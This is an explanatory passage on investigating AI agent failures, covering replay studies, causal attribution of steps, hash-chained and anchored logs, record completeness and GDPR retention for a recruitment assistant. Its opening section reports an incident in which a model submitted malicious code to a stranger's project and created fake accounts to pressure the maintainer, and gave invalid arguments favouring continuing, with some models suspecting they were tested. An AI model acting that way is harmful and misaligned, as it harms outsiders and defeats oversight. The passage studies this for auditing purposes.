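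On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those 10 were runs of Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

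Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it thought they were simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They used compaction, a standard process in which a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. They produced a summary of the run, ending where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones.

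They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. For each model, they ran 25 replays with no additions and 25 more at each even number of additions up to 16, for a total of 225. Another model simulated the results of every tool call, so nothing reached the internet. In separate trials, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

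| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording, few or no additions | The model attacked, and often denied that this would harm a real person when asked |
| About 4 additions | When asked, it began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and not allowed |
| 16 additions | It still attacked in all 25 replays |
| 16 additions and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | It attacked in 3 of 25 replays |

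The additions changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a lack of information about the maintainer doesn't explain the attack. The explicit prohibition prevented the attack in 22 of 25 replays. It failed in the other three, which is still alarming given how plain the instruction was.

These results don't entirely rule out a mistaken belief. As the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for this, and every one favoured continuing. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers also keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they lacked details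 of the training.

Asking a model about its behaviour is no substitute for a replay. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

A replay can also fail because the model recognises it as a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it so often suspected it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended), so it may not show the same restraint in real work.

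The team also wrote 100 different simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was specific to one transcript. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, so its behaviour in the original run was evidently not a one-off. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

### Which step of an agent mattered

The AISI researchers changed what the agent knew at one point. An investigator may instead want to know which of an agent's own steps produced a result. This is difficult because changing one step can alter every step after it. Mahale shows the problem with an artificial chain of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. For the screening assistant, 1 could mean "favours the applicant".

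- Step 0 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the result.
- Step 1, a document search, is also 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 is another step with no effect.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

The result is Y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, where a₁ and a₃ are the values of steps 1 and 3. In the original run, the four steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so Y was 1.

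To measure a step's effect, the investigator draws its value again many times, averages the new results and subtracts the original Y. The answer depends on what the later steps do in the meantime:

- **Marginal total effect:** the later steps choose again with fresh randomness.
- **Common-random-numbers total effect:** the later steps choose again but reuse the random numbers from the original run.
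- **Direct effect:** the later steps keep their original values.

| Step | Marginal total effect | Common-random-numbers total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, document search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The marginal measure gives step 0 the same importance as the document search. When the investigator redraws step 0, the search runs again with fresh randomness and finds the unfavourable document half the time. The average Y falls from 1 to 0.5 because of the new search, not step 0. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every possible run of this chain, so more replays wouldn't separate them.

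Reusing the original random numbers solves this. Step 0 then changes nothing, because the search finds the same document as before. Redrawing the search still lowers the average to 0.5. Half of that effect is direct, and the other half comes from the tool call that follows the search.

Another, simpler precaution is to keep step 0 as it was, rerun everything after it with fresh randomness, and use the average of those reruns as the baseline instead of the single original result. Both averages are then 0.5, and the false effect disappears. The 20 unchanged replays of the CV serve the same purpose, so the investigator should compare the altered CV with them and not with the original score of 91.

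However, a step with zero total effect may still have influenced the output. On about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the search. If the search produced 1 and the tool call 0, Y is 0.5. Changing the search to 0 while reusing the random numbers changes the tool call to 1, so Y is still 0.5. The two changes cancel, and both total effects are zero. Holding the tool call at 0 prevents this cancellation and gives a direct effect of −0.25 for the search. The changes cancel exactly only when the two paths have equal weight, a worst case that Mahale chose deliberately.

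A zero can also mean that the test never changed anything. If a step always produces the same value in the same situation, redrawing it returns that value every time. The investigator should check how often the redrawn value differed from the original, and force a different value if it never did.

Sound methods can identify different steps because they measure different things. Mahale compared the common-random-numbers measure with Shah's earlier rule, which selects the last step at which the outcome could still have changed. On 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule always identified the tool call, while Mahale's measure identified the document search 52 times. An employer that reports "the step that caused the rejection" should explain which of these two meanings it intends.

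All of these results come from artificial chains. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the signals in ordinary monitoring tools, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, identify the steps that matter causally. Mahale did not run it because no live regulated system was available, so this work does not show how misleading those signals are in practice.

### The records that Mahale's specification requires

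Mahale's Appendix A lists 12 requirements for a record that would support this kind of analysis. They fall into three cumulative levels above what the Act's documentation and logging rules already provide.

| Purpose | Required records |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the run | R1: an identifier for the run, the order of steps, and which step's output each one used<br>R2: the type of each step<br>R3: every input and output, or a hash with the content kept elsewhere<br>R4: the versioned rule that produced the decision, with no model call inside it |
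| Replay it with one change | R5: the key behind each random choice, based only on the run, step and replay number<br>R6: the probabilities at each random choice<br>R7: versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether batch size can affect results<br>R8: whether each tool is safe to run again<br>R9: any outside data a tool read, and when |
| Defend the finding | R10: records kept as long as the technical documentation<br>R11: one party responsible for the whole record, or a shared key and a list of who holds what<br>R12: whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a ratio of effects could not be calculated |

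The entry for application 48817 meets most of the first level. It falls short of the second because it has a seed but no probabilities or details of the supplier's hardware. Mahale considers R5 the most important requirement to adopt early, because it costs nothing at the design stage and nobody can add it later. R6 is the most expensive, and the estimates are still possible without it, but less precise.

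The employer could identify the white sentence without the second level because the test changed an input and repeated the whole run, and the effect was large. The second level's fuller record is more useful for an agent with many steps, or when someone has to explain one particular run rather than the average of many.

### How accurately models find the faulty step

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so developers often use another model to identify the step in the log that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual measures. Step accuracy is the share of failures for which the model identifies the earliest step whose error led to the failure. Agent accuracy is the share for which it identifies the right agent, which is easier because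 one agent may take many steps.

Current methods have low accuracy. *DeFA* (2026) includes results on the 184 failed runs of the Who&When benchmark for a common baseline, in which a model judges the log step by step. Across three sets of results, the baseline identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases, the exact step in 22% to 27%, and a step within three of the right one in about 60%. More elaborate methods do better, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared.

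Who&When relies on people to judge where each run went wrong. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses a method closer to replay. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes (*ReCast*, 2026).

Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can give away the answer. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have changed the ranking. The paper also criticised a third benchmark, Aegis, for lenient scoring.

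An employer could still use such a model to decide where to start. If it predicts step 14, the investigator can begin the replays a few steps either side. But the model gets the exact step wrong about three times in four, so the employer shouldn't tell an applicant or a regulator that step 14 was the cause without testing it.

### What different investigators can establish

The employer, its suppliers and a regulator can all investigate the same deviation and reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model for AI forensics around this. (They use the term for investigations of AI systems, not for the use of AI in detective work.) The model has four phases, which are collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describes each at three degrees of access. Applied to the screening assistant, it looks like this:

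| Access | Likely investigator | Available evidence | What the investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The language model's supplier | Weights, training data, server records | Whether training or a server fault contributed |
| Grey-box | The software company or the employer | Prompts, CV text, documents, tool calls | Which recorded input changes the result |
| Black-box | An outside regulator | Submitted CVs and their results | Whether the system treats matched CVs differently |

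The replays of application 48817 are grey-box tests. They can identify the sentence in white text as the trigger, but not what in the model's training led it to follow that sentence. An outsider without the stored prompt could still submit the CV with and without the sentence, but could not be sure of testing the same system.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate how investigators' findings can differ with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that uses it finds that a suspicious document in its index does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's provider traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The regulator arrives after an update and can only describe what the system appeared to do. The paper rates the firm's finding as medium confidence, the provider's as high and the regulator's as low. The high rating seems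 generous, since the paper also warns that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and don't automatically prove a cause.

In practice, investigators' access is seldom so neatly divided. In 2025, Anthropic had access to its own models and servers, but its privacy controls kept engineers from seeing some of the conversations they needed. AISI had full transcripts and the models' unsummarised reasoning, so it could show which changes to the summary stopped the attack, but it could not examine the training it suspected was the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that access is often fragmented, and describe their workflow as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations.

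They also identify a missing tool that would help the employer: a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved data and server conditions that produced it. The entry for application 48817 gives the model as version 4.2 because the supplier's software returned that name. If the supplier had changed the model without renaming it, the employer could run 20 careful replays on the wrong model and couldn't tell from the entry.

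## Checking that the record is complete and true

The replays of application 48817 started from its log entry, so they are only as reliable as that entry. An auditor has to check separately that the log's entries haven't changed since the software wrote them, that there is an entry for every application and every step, and that each entry was true when written. A tamper-evident log reveals later changes, so it helps only with the first check.

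### A hash chain on three entries

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash, and the calculation of that code also includes the code of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

Real systems commonly use the SHA-256 function for H. The toy version below is easy to forge, but a reader can check it by hand. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the score, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The starting code is 100.

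| Entry | Score | Calculation | Code | Code if the first score were 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 31 × 100 + 91 = 3,191 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 38 | 31 × 200 + 38 = 6,238 | 256 | 633 |
| 3 | 64 | 31 × 256 + 64 = 8,000 | 24 | 744 |

If a manager changes the 91 to 71 to hide the mistake with the injected CV, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 180 for the first entry instead of the logged 200. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third entry's code would then have to be 282.

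A manager who controls the log can get round this by replacing all three codes with 180, 633 and 744. The new chain is consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final code elsewhere would notice. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain without the third. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI agents in biology, therefore lets the person checking supply the latest code and the number of entries from an independent source. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. A plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, because there was no later event to expose the change.

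Even if the final code is safe, a chain can't reveal that the software failed to write an entry. If the assistant scored a fourth applicant and recorded nothing, the chain would still end at 24. It also can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. If the assistant gave the second applicant 83 and faulty software wrote 38, the log would still pass verification, which shows only that the entries haven't changed since they were written.

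### What each kind of anchor makes the reader trust

Anchoring means keeping the latest code where the log's operator can't change it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an anchor can show that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and that any later change would be detectable. The anchor contains only the code, so no CV has to leave the employer. The methods that Bindschaedler and colleagues compare differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust.

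| Method | Where the code goes | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local hash chain | Nowhere else | The log's operator |
| Signed digest | The operator signs a summary and gives out copies | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Time-stamping authority | An outside service signs the code and the time | That service |
| Transparency log | A public log that only accepts additions | The operator of the public log |
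| Public blockchain | A ledger shared by many computers | That the ledger stays available and its entries stay final |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile when organisations in a dispute had not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. The employer and the software company can avoid that situation by naming a time-stamping service in their contract. Cost is a weaker objection to a blockchain than it used to be. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If each application produces three entries, the employer would pay about $50 a year on the cheaper network.

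If the employer anchors its log every midnight, someone has until the end of 10 March to rewrite that day's 09:14 entry without leaving a trace. A nightly anchor would have been enough here, because the recruiter didn't find the problem until the next morning.

### Entries that go missing

A log can lose entries without any tampering. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. The software saves each decision to a hash chain before returning it, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage, over 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the chain exactly once.

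Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed a save before the data had reached the disk. In five runs, crashes destroyed seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with the clients' own records.

The safer design slows the system down, but one customer could still get a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop. The screening assistant needs far fewer, so the employer could easily adopt a rule of "no score without a record", as long as it accepts that scoring stops when the log fails. Shaw did not test power cuts or a dishonest operator.

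The chain also recorded decisions that may never have taken effect. Clients received no answer to 287 of them, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the normal client software's two-second timeout. An entry showing that a rejection email was approved is therefore weak evidence that the applicant received it.

Accountants distinguish between occurrence (everything in the books happened) and completeness (everything that happened is in the books). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies both tests to agents by comparing an agent's log with a record kept by someone else and checking that each entry in either one appears in the other. In a hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The signature on the agent's log is valid, but the log lists three emails with attachments and the mail server shows four. The log may have lost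 an entry, the agent may have bypassed it, or an employee may have used the same account, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the fourth email broke the approval rule.

One proven violation refutes such a claim, but to support it the auditor needs evidence that covers every email. Zhao proves, under explicit assumptions, that no sound rule can support the claim from the audited party's records alone, however well signatures protect them.

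For the screening assistant, the careers portal's list of applications could be the second record. If the portal received 2,000 applications and the log has 1,997, three are missing. The auditor should compare identifiers as well as totals, since one missing entry and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged. The comparison is weaker evidence if the same company writes both records.

### Can a reader tell that a record is wrong?

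In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who was absent from an agent's run can check the record its harness wrote. They first audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, using a language model that had to cite the file and line behind each verdict. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept a log, but only the framework wrote it. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard.

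The researchers then ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, eight modelled on real production failures and six from a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs in total. Three language models and a panel of people read the resulting records. They had to name the fault the agent was dealing with and, in separate sessions, judge whether a record had been altered. There were 115 altered records and 115 unaltered originals.

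| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Records clearly help a reader to understand a run. With only the final code, the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But a reader who understands a record may not notice that it is wrong. Gemini caught 85% of the altered records, though it also rejected two in five sound ones. The researchers refined the alterations until another model could hardly tell the two versions apart, so cruder changes would probably be easier to notice.

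The models also overstated how many of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own words. They put the share at 87% to 96%, but a mechanical check found 41% to 69%. An employer that uses a language model to review its log should therefore check the cited entries itself.

Some records were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made, though all 19 looked orderly. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made a harness write 28 false records while it ran, and the harness's own hash-chain check passed all 28.

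The researchers found the missing calls because they kept a second record outside the harness. This record covered all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records in both directions. The researchers fixed every comparison rule before starting 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing anything false. It correctly reported that 15 of those 84 were missing tool calls, which SWE-agent had left out.

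An earlier test on 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek V4 caught 109. Its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because the researchers added exceptions after reading the records. Using only the exceptions they had named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the later exceptions reduced this to one. A deliberate attacker is harder to catch than these figures suggest. A model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 false additions past the original check, although a repaired check stopped all 50 in the second round.

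These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox that captured all the traffic. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could connect to the outside only through the logging software. An employer whose assistant runs on a software company's servers can't see all the traffic, but it could ask the company to obtain the language-model supplier's copies of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second record exactly.

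A second record can confirm that a model wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true. In the earlier example with three agents, it would confirm that the CV reader reported a licence, even though the applicant had none.

### What 8.3 milliseconds and 617 findings establish

Such records need not slow agents down much, though companies may object that they would. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures the delay added by Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the check and the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The assistant took 1.9 seconds to score application 48817, so the median delay would add less than half a percent to that time.

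This is good evidence that speed is no reason to go without a tamper-evident record. It doesn't show whether the record survives a database crash, which is what Shaw measured, or whether every action passes through Aegis. Signed records reach the top of Nian and colleagues' four-level integrity scale, but the scale measures only protection against later changes, so a signed log with half its entries missing would get the same grade.

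Nian and colleagues' other prominent figure is 617 security findings from an automated code scan of six open-source agent projects. The scan classed 269 as critical. Nearly two thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The researchers describe these as security measurements, not direct measures of whether anyone could audit the projects. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and a project with many findings could still keep a good log. The figure suggests that basic precautions are often missing, but the *Hearsay* audit is much more direct evidence about records.

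### When a true record can't support a legal finding

A log could be unchanged, complete and true and still not settle a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, the July 2026 report cited earlier on human oversight, argues that to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events, a record needs both a way to match the events to the legal category and the relation between events on which the answer depends. The report illustrates this with four questions, applied here to recruitment.

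| Legal question | What a bare log might show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The assistant sent a text to a server | Whether the text contained protected data, and whose server it was |
| Could a person have intervened? | The assistant rejected an applicant at 09:14 | Whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a medical file and another scored the applicant | Whether anything from the file reached the second agent |
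| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent used a recruiter's account | Whether the recruiter's permission was still in force |

A bare log of this kind may satisfy at least part of the duty in Article 12, which does not require legal labels or links between events, without letting a reader answer any of the four questions. The report calls the legal part of its argument defensible but contestable. It claims only that the two features are necessary, so a record that has both may still be false.

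A record can meet the report's criterion without labels if something else serves the same purpose. For example, a lawyer who reads a stored CV can see that it mentions an illness, even if no field marks it as health data. Relations are harder to add later. If nobody recorded when the recruiter's permission ended, the lawyer can't learn it from the CV.

Nobody has tested the criterion yet. The planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a bare log, a log with links between events, and a log with both links and legal categories. If the panel with the bare log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with links and legal categories, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The criterion excludes statistical questions, such as whether the assistant discriminates against people with career breaks.

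### An acceptance test for the log

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. The employer can test this directly before it relies on a log. Zhao outlines a test with planted violations but has not run one. A version for the screening assistant could go as follows:

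1. One person prepares 200 invented applications, plants deviations in 20 of them and seals the list.
2. A separate copy of the assistant processes all 200 and writes its normal log.
3. An auditor who was absent receives only that log and the written definition of expected behaviour.
4. For each suspected deviation, the auditor names the application, the fault, the likely trigger and the entries that support the answer. "Cannot tell from the log" is an acceptable answer.
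5. A third person compares the answers with the sealed list.

The planted cases should include faults in the log itself as well as in the scores.

| Planted deviation | What the auditor should reconstruct | Likely weakness if the auditor can't |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction raises a score | The sentence, the score and the model version | No stored CV text |
| The assistant reads an outdated scoring guide | Which version it read | No version for retrieved documents |
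| Software reads "9.1 out of 10" as 9 out of 100 | The model's full answer and the misread score | Only the final number stored |
| A recruiter's approval arrives after the rejection email | The order and times of both events | No entry for the email |
| The software scores an application without writing an entry | That an application is missing | No second record, or no shared identifiers |

Suppose the auditor reports 17 deviations, of which 15 are on the sealed list and two are false alarms. The auditor names the wrong trigger for three of the 15 and misses five other deviations on the list. That makes five omissions and five errors, counting both false alarms and wrong triggers as errors. A single percentage would not distinguish omissions from errors, which need different remedies.

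The third person should then look up each omission in the log. If the evidence is there, the auditor overlooked it, and clearer fields or better search tools may help. If it isn't, the software has to record more. When an application has no entry at all, the auditor may be unable to notice this from the log alone. A second round, in which the auditor also gets the portal's list of applications, shows whether comparing that list with the log would reveal the missing entry.

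The employer should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Twenty planted deviations are enough to expose large gaps, but even if the auditor finds them all, the true omission rate could be as high as 14%, as with the 20 replays earlier. With 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Any lost entry that neither round reveals should count as a failure, whatever the overall score.

A change to the harness, the extraction software or the log format can remove a field without anyone noticing, so the employer should repeat the test after each change. The employer should plant different deviations each time and use an auditor who hasn't seen the earlier list.

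## Deciding what to keep, for how long and who may read it

Keeping every CV in full for years is the surest way to pass such a test, but the GDPR restricts this. The employer must collect personal data for a stated purpose, hold no more than is necessary for that purpose (minimisation) and delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose (storage limitation). The white sentence in application 48817 was in the same document as the applicant's name, address and employment history, so the employer could not keep the evidence without keeping personal data.

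### What data protection authorities say about AI logs

Data protection authorities want logs to be small but full enough to explain a decision. In *Agentic artificial intelligence*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advises organisations to log only what they need for adequate traceability and security, to pseudonymise it, and to set expiry dates. It also recommends being able to repeat a decision, which requires recording the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps, and settings such as the seed and temperature. These records make up most of the finished entry for application 48817.

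DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, says organisations should configure an AI system to minimise data unless this conflicts with their duty to prove compliance. DSK also wants a record of which data each system processed. If a system supports decisions, DSK expects the parts of its output that matter to the decision to be deterministic and reproducible. Taken literally, this requirement rules out an assistant that scores the same CV 71 in the morning and 74 in the afternoon, however good its log is.

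The minimum amount of data depends on the purpose, so the employer should write the purpose down carefully. Checking that the assistant is running justifies logging a time and a status code. Finding out why it gave a wrong or unfair score justifies keeping CV text for a limited period. Neither purpose justifies ranking recruiters by speed. DSK treats further training on a system's inputs and outputs as a change of purpose that must satisfy the GDPR separately, so the software company can't simply train its next version on the employer's log.

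Applicants' rights to see, correct and erase their data can also extend to logs, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. To answer a request, the employer first has to find the data, which is easy if every entry carries the application number but much harder with several agents. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), from CIANum, France's advisory council on AI, warns that a person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it ended up, or which organisation to ask.

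A score of 91 was wrong about the applicant, but the log entry accurately records what the assistant produced, so the employer should add a linked correction without changing the original. DSK notes that logging duties can override an erasure request. The AI Act's logging duty can't do so before it applies, so until then the employer would need another ground to refuse, such as defending a legal claim. If the employer does have to delete a CV, the hash chain stays intact as long as the chained entry contains only the hash of the text.

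More specific guidance may follow. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, promised joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

### Four ways to reduce what the log exposes

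| Method | What it protects | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes names, addresses or health details from the text | The removed words may include the trigger, and nobody can replay the original input |
| Pseudonyms | Replaces identities with codes and keeps the key elsewhere | Extra time to contact anyone, and an inexact replay if the model saw the real name |
| Separate stores | Keeps CV text away from people who need only scores and versions | A second permission, and broken references if one store deletes first |
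| Short retention with a hold | Deletes most texts early and keeps those linked to an alarm | Everything that nobody flagged in time |

Redaction is the most damaging to an investigation. Suppose the assistant gives a low score to an applicant who wrote that she took 14 months off to care for her mother. Redaction software might remove that sentence because it concerns a relative's health, and the log would no longer show the reason for the low score.

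Redaction also protects applicants less than it appears to. Draft EDPB guidelines set three tests for anonymous data, according to Europrivacy, a certification scheme. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. If the data fails any test, the organisation has to analyse it further before calling it anonymous. A CV without a name would often fail the first test, because few people share the same four employers and dates. The GDPR would then still apply to the redacted log, so the employer would have lost evidence without reducing its legal duties.

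It is better to remove unnecessary details before scoring, as the employer already does with dates of birth. The log then contains the model's exact input, and a name that has been removed can't influence the model.

Separate stores hinder an investigator the least, and the employer can combine them with pseudonyms and a hold, which suspends deletion of particular records. CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026), retention guidance for employers from France's data protection authority, describes a similar practice for staff activity logs. When an incident needs analysis or may lead to proceedings, the organisation records that it is extracting the relevant data, then keeps the extract separately until the proceedings end. For the screening assistant, the hold should cover ordinary cases as well as suspicious ones, because the investigation of the white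 sentence needed the records of the 90 unlicensed applicants who were not shortlisted as much as those of the nine who were.

If the retention period is short, the employer may delete the inputs from before a change by the time an alarm detects it. The CUSUM chart with the higher limit took an average of 21 days to detect a four-point rise in rejections among applicants with career breaks. If the employer deleted texts after 30 days, an investigator would then have only nine days of CVs from before the change, and none if the alarm came ten days later than average.

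### How much to store

Disk space is seldom a good reason to delete. If each entry takes 40 KB including its texts, 2,000 entries a day take up 80 MB, or about 15 GB over six months (183 days). An agent that searches documents and calls tools might produce 2 MB per run. At the same volume, that is 4 GB a day and about 730 GB over six months, which still fits on an ordinary external drive. Privacy is the stronger reason to keep less, because six months of full entries contain 366,000 CVs.

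Keeping a random sample reduces that number but also discards most of the deviations. If one case in 1,000 deviates, six months contain 366 deviations, and a 5% random sample keeps about 18 of them.

The employer can do much better by keeping every flagged case plus a random sample of the rest. A flag might come from a failed rule, a recruiter's correction or an applicant's complaint. If D is the number of deviations, d the share that someone or something flags, and s the sampling rate, then

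deviations kept = D × (d + (1 − d) × s)

Suppose the flags catch 80% of deviations and wrongly mark 1% of normal cases. With a 5% sample of the unflagged cases, the results over six months are as follows.

| Rule | Entries kept | Deviations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% random sample | 18,300 | 18 |
| Flagged cases only | 3,949 | 293 |
| Flagged cases and 5% of the rest | 22,052 | 296 |

To keep 296 deviations by random sampling alone, the employer would have to keep 81% of all entries.

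The sample accounts for 18,103 entries and only about four more deviations, but those four are the only evidence of what the flags miss. Suppose the employer learns about hidden white text a year later. Software can search the sample for it, and if it finds four unflagged cases, the employer can multiply by 20 and estimate that there were about 80. The estimate is rough (the true number could be from about 20 to 200), but the flagged cases alone would give no estimate. The employer also needs the sample to see how the system normally behaves. In a log of flagged cases only, one entry in 13 is a deviation, while the true rate is one in 1,000.

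The software should sample whole applications, so that the score, the rule check and the recruiter's decision stay together. It should choose them by a method that nobody can manipulate, such as a calculation on the application number with a secret key, so that no one can keep awkward cases out of the sample. The log should also record the sampling rate.

The employer should keep the small fields (times, versions, scores, decisions and a marker for career breaks) for every applicant. Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment* reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review them for bias every month. About 3,000 applicants a month have a career break. In a 5% sample of 150, the standard error of their rejection rate would be 3.7 percentage points, so the employer could easily mistake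 a four-point rise for chance. Keeping the fields for all 3,000 reduces the standard error to 0.8 points.

Once the Act's six-month minimum applies, deleting logged texts earlier would be risky unless data protection law required it. The employer can keep everything for six months and then apply the rule. Most corrections and complaints will have arrived by then, so the flags will cover more of the deviations.

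### When six months is too short

Suppose the assistant rejects a woman with a career break on 10 March 2026, and the employer fills the post on 1 June. In France, CNIL lets employers and recruitment agencies keep a rejected candidate's file for five years after the post is filled, as evidence in case of discrimination claims, and marks the period as set by law. Her file would remain until June 2031, but her entry in a log with six-month retention would be deleted on 10 September 2026. The employer would still have her CV but not the score that led to her rejection.

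CNIL's entry on rejected candidates does not mention AI scores, so it is unclear whether they belong in the file. An employer that has to defend the rejection would want them there. A random sample would be little help, because it has only a 5% chance of including the rejected candidate. The small fields recorded for all applicants are also useful, since a discrimination claim usually depends on how the employer treated other people.

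Some faults also take longer than six months to become visible. If a slow decline in one group's scores takes eight months to show, the texts from the first two months are already gone. An unlicensed nurse might work for a year before a patient complains.

A French employer could use the following periods. Time limits for claims differ between countries, so the first row would change elsewhere.

| Part of the record | How long to keep it |
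|---|---|
| Times, versions, score, human decision, hashes | Five years after the post is filled |
| CV text, finished prompt, full output, written reasoning | Six months for everyone, then only flagged cases and the sample |
| Anything under a hold | Until the inquiry or legal case ends |
| Records of which staff opened which entries | Six months to a year |

The last row follows CNIL's recommendation for activity logs kept to detect intrusions and audit security. The records in the first row take up only about 1.1 GB over five years, but they cover 3.65 million applications and still need protection. CNIL recommends moving files kept only as evidence into a separate archive, where specifically authorised people can consult them occasionally and for a stated reason.

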